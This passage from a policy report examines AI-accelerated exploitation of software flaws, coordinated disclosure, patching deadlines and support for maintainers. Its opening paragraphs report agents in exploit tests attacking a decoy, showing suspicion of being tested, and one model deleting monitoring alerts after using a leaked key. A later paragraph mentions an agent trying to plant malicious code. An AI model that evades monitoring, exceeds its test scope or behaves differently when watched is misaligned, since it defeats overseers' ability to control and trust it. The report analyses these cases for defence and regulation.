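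Exploit tests also put agents under unusual pressure, because some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI later gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation that included a decoy in the surrounding systems. In the updated version of this test, Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of cases and solved the assigned task in 0.3%. Astra never attacked the decoy and solved the task in 1.3% of cases. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

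There had been a warning in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that the designers of a Cyber Range test had accidentally left in a log. It used the key to reach the monitoring system and deleted the alerts its attack had caused. OpenAI fixed the mistake and described the technique in the system card as realistic but unintended. Aviation regulators would call such an event a near miss. If developers were required to report near misses in exploit tests, other testers could check their own set-ups.

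Such a rule could also require testers to keep agents off outside networks by default, separate the runs from each other, and have someone watching who can stop a run. The revised ExploitGym already runs offline, and AISI has restricted internet access since its own incident. Because offline tests can understate an agent's ability, a regulator would probably have to allow exceptions for tests that can't work without the internet.

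## Disclosure and patching when fixes can be turned into attacks quickly

Installing the fix for a known vulnerability protects a machine, whatever AI developers do about their models. But attackers can now turn a fix into an exploit faster than most organisations install it. In the PaperCut campaign of August 2026, hackers attacked hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure. Organisations typically take weeks to deal with a flaw, even one that attackers are already using. The US government has responded with deadlines as short as three days, which many organisations would struggle to meet.

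### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP flaws

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker may share its fix early with companies that distribute the software, so that users can install it as soon as the flaw becomes public. The PHP developers did this with the two October 2026 flaws known together as PHP2Shell.

The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports, citing WIRED, that researchers at the security company Calif found the PHP flaws and built exploits in early August, using AI tools and their own expertise. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that the PHP developers wrote fixes and gave them in advance to the makers of Linux distributions, which supply PHP to many servers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had rules against the attack in place about nine hours before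 the announcement.

Word of the flaws still got out before the planned release. According to the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and the CVE numbers were circulating by 20 October. The fixes came out on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule. Cybernews' *PHP's nightmare is far from over* reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes and millions by early the next day. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates.

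Hardly any of these attempts are known to have worked. Amazon said attackers were "broadly" exploiting the flaws, but on 24 October the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, still knew of no successful attack. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* later reported the first confirmed success, against a researcher's decoy server running the last version before the fix. Attackers may have broken into other servers without anyone noticing. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, one obstacle was that attackers had to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target.

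### Assumptions that no longer hold

Coordinated disclosure works best if nobody else finds the flaw while the maker is writing the fix. After Calif found the PHP flaws, OpenAI and the security company Wiz each found them independently with the help of AI. Both helped to disclose the flaws, but a criminal with similar tools would have kept them secret. Australia's signals intelligence agency says researchers have reproduced many of Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, so this doesn't show that criminals would have found the same flaws first.

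Software makers also put off fixing flaws that look too hard to exploit. Researchers had identified some of the faults behind PHP2Shell in 2024 and judged them too complex to use. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Other makers may now have to review old reports they set aside for the same reason.

Users relied on attackers needing time and skill to work out what a fix had repaired. In the PaperCut case, researchers with language models built working exploits within a day, and the framework exploit_agent appears to automate the same work for criminals. But the delay hasn't disappeared. The PHP fixes were public for at least three days before anyone confirmed a successful attack, even though a video and corrected code had appeared even earlier. A complicated flaw may still give defenders some time, but they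 can't know in advance how much.

Project Zero's plan to cut the deadline for software makers to fix flaws from 90 days to 30 would leave less time for somebody else to find a flaw, but it could also make flaws public before a fix exists. If Calif reported the PHP flaws as soon as it had exploits, the developers took about 11 weeks to fix them, within the 90-day limit. Under a 30-day deadline, the details could have come out about seven weeks before the fix, unless the shorter deadline had made the developers work faster. Short deadlines probably suit a large company with paid staff better than a small open-source project.

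### How long organisations take to patch

In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before (CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43 (Heaton, 2026, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*). Both findings come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

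If organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of these flaws, the 43-day median probably covers only the flaws they fixed, and the typical flaw stays open longer. But a full fix presumably covers every affected machine in an organisation, so individual machines are often fixed sooner.

Even a true median of 43 days would be slow. Suppose that the same share of the remaining organisations finishes patching each day, and that half have finished by day 43. After four days, when the PaperCut attacks came, 94% would still have at least one vulnerable machine, and after two weeks 80% would.

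Some owners have no simple fix to install. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that no longer had active support. The PHP developers published fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but only as source code that users had to build themselves, and they published none for 7.3 and earlier. Some Linux distributions offer their own fixes for old versions. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that one volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no updates on the day of the release, so its users had to look elsewhere. Hal Pomeranz, a computer forensics expert, expects that many devices with PHP built in will never get the fix.

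### Official deadlines

On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced its earlier patching rules with a directive, BOD 26-04. Federal civilian agencies must meet its deadlines by 7 December, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

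Each deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether the flaw is on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or only partial control. The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| Open to the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not on the list | Deadline if on the list |
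|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

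The check is needed because a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. CISA's guidance tells staff to collect evidence before they install the fix and to finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw being added to the list, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

Better AI agents could shorten some of these deadlines without any change to the directive. CERT/CC counts an attack as automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding a target to exploiting it. Once an agent can do this for a flaw that gives total control of an internet-facing machine, the deadline falls from 14 days to three, even if nobody has used the flaw yet.

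CISA's list may lag behind attackers, since it lacked most of the flaws they used against VulnCheck's decoys in early 2026. Lawyers writing for Mondaq also note that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws without a fix.

Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks, and the lawyers call the new ones "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA replies that few flaws need to be fixed that quickly. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that at one agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws would have needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could have waited for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, still doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

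Private companies may find a three-day deadline even harder to meet. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says organisations scan for vulnerabilities once a week at best, and often once a month or a quarter. At that pace, the deadline could pass before an organisation knew it had the flaw.

In Britain, the NCSC relies mainly on advice. The 2024 edition of its guidance suggests updating internet-facing software within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (May 2026) of a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws. He advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems,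 turn on automatic updates and replace technology that no longer gets fixes.

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme that customers increasingly require of their suppliers. Since April 2026, a company fails automatically if it doesn't install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days, as Kehoe explains in *Avoiding the auto-fail under Cyber Essentials’ new rules*. It also fails if it doesn't use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on a cloud service that offers it, according to GRC Solutions' *The Cyber Essentials scheme’s 2026 update*.

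Hindustan Times reports that India's cybersecurity agency recommends a much shorter deadline, asking organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible".

A company that took the full five days to patch that the NCSC's guidance allows could still have been hit by the PaperCut attacks on day four. When an organisation can't patch fast enough, it has to disconnect the system or block the attack some other way. For the PHP flaws, the NCSC advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider taking systems offline.

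### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting rules apply from September 2026 and most other requirements from December 2027, according to Clubic's *Dette technique et IA*. Under Article 14, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The maker must also inform affected users.

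These duties begin only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw. A maker doesn't have to report a flaw just because a researcher has privately told it about one, so the Act leaves most of coordinated disclosure unchanged. The PHP case is borderline, because for several days there were millions of attempts but no confirmed success. Early reports can help authorities warn other organisations, but users still have to install the fix.

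### The dispute over publishing exploits

Defenders can use a published exploit to test their systems, their detection rules and the fix, but it also gives attackers a finished tool. Peng and colleagues' tests suggested that agents can use published exploits effectively.

How much attackers gain from a published exploit depends on how hard it is to write. For a simple flaw, withholding the exploit may give defenders only an extra day or so, because an agent can write one from the fix. PHP2Shell was much harder to exploit, and a reliable public exploit in the first few days would probably have led to many break-ins. Researchers therefore have good reason to publish the affected versions, the fix and any workarounds immediately, but to hold back working exploits for difficult flaws until users have had time to update.

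The hundreds of PHP exploits that didn't work were of little use to attackers but still took defenders time to check, since any of them might have been real. If each of 300 exploits took half an hour to test, checking them all would take 150 hours, and every team that worked alone would repeat the effort. A trusted group would save much of this work by testing each exploit once and publishing the results. Help Net Security describes the checking as a job for the whole security community but doesn't say how much of it teams shared.

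Exploit benchmarks such as ExploitGym and CVE-Bench could also help attackers. AI developers and governments use them to decide how to release a model, and defenders use them to learn which mitigations work. But an attacker could use the same vulnerable software and automatic grading to improve an agent.

A benchmark of old, simple flaws probably adds little to what attackers can do, because systems such as CVE-GENIE can already reproduce many flaws cheaply. A benchmark of recent flaws with working exploits would help attackers much more. Researchers can leave out the exploits and delay release until most users have patched. But waiting makes the test less informative, because newer models may have learned the public exploits by then, as GPT-6 Astra apparently had for ExploitBench.

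### Too few maintainers

A person has to confirm every flaw that AI finds, write or review a fix, and check that the fix doesn't break anything. PHP runs around 70% of websites, but the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Many smaller projects depend entirely on volunteers.

The foundation's own review found that the developers had known about the underlying problem for two years. They didn't consider it urgent, and they debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. More time from experienced developers might have settled that question, but another bug report wouldn't have.

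AI makes reports much easier to produce, including worthless ones. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed it, according to Clubic. The pause also removed a source of rewards for good reports about open-source software. Genuine findings can arrive in large numbers too. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone. Firefox has a paid security team to deal with them, but most open-source projects don't.

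AI developers offer some help through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which included Calif's work on PHP, and Anthropic's fund for open-source software. Help with finding flaws adds to a small team's work unless the finder also supplies a tested fix or pays for someone to review it. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, enough to pay eight developers $150,000 each for a year. Funding maintainers may now protect users more than funding further searches, at least in projects that already have a backlog of confirmed flaws.

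Software makers can also reduce the number of flaws that need fixing. Whitehouse recommends programming methods that prevent memory errors, and containment that limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw. Both take years to introduce into old software, so they won't help much with the current backlog.

### Measures that match the ways in

About 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with an exploited vulnerability, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's latest annual report, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote-access services. The 88% figure covers all incidents, not only those involving AI.

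The agents in the 2026 attacks mostly used the same weaknesses, apart from phishing. The table matches defensive measures with attacks they might have stopped.

| Measure | Attacks it might have stopped | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | NetScaler, Marimo and PaperCut servers with known flaws | Useless before a fix exists or on unsupported devices |
| Fewer services open to the internet | The university server with a new flaw in MONAI Label | Public websites have to stay reachable |
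| Strong passwords and multi-factor authentication | Password guessing at an industry standards body | Some stolen keys work without a login |
| Regular replacement of keys | The Greek government body, whose keys had leaked in 2022 | Doesn't help if the attacker steals the new keys |
| Testing an organisation's own websites | The teachers' union with a fault in account creation | Needs skilled staff or an outside firm |

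Taking a service off the public internet helps protect it from flaws that nobody knows about yet and gives staff more time to fix known ones. Under BOD 26-04, disconnecting a machine from the internet can extend a three-day deadline to 60 days if the flaw isn't on CISA's list.

Patching matters less once an attacker is inside a network. CISA focused its directive on internet-facing systems because attackers already inside mostly use valid passwords and badly configured systems, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). The agency recommends secure settings, dividing networks into separate parts, and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. These measures would have made it harder for the agents in the 2026 attacks to move around with stolen keys and guessed passwords.

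Automatic updates also carry risks. A faulty update can stop a system from working, so the NCSC advises organisations to test updates and consider installing them in stages. If an attacker planted malicious code in a project, as an agent tried to do during AISI's tests in July, automatic updates would also spread it quickly. For a small business with no security staff, these risks are probably smaller than the risk of never installing the fix. A power company has more reason to test each update first, and to keep its control systems off the internet while it does.
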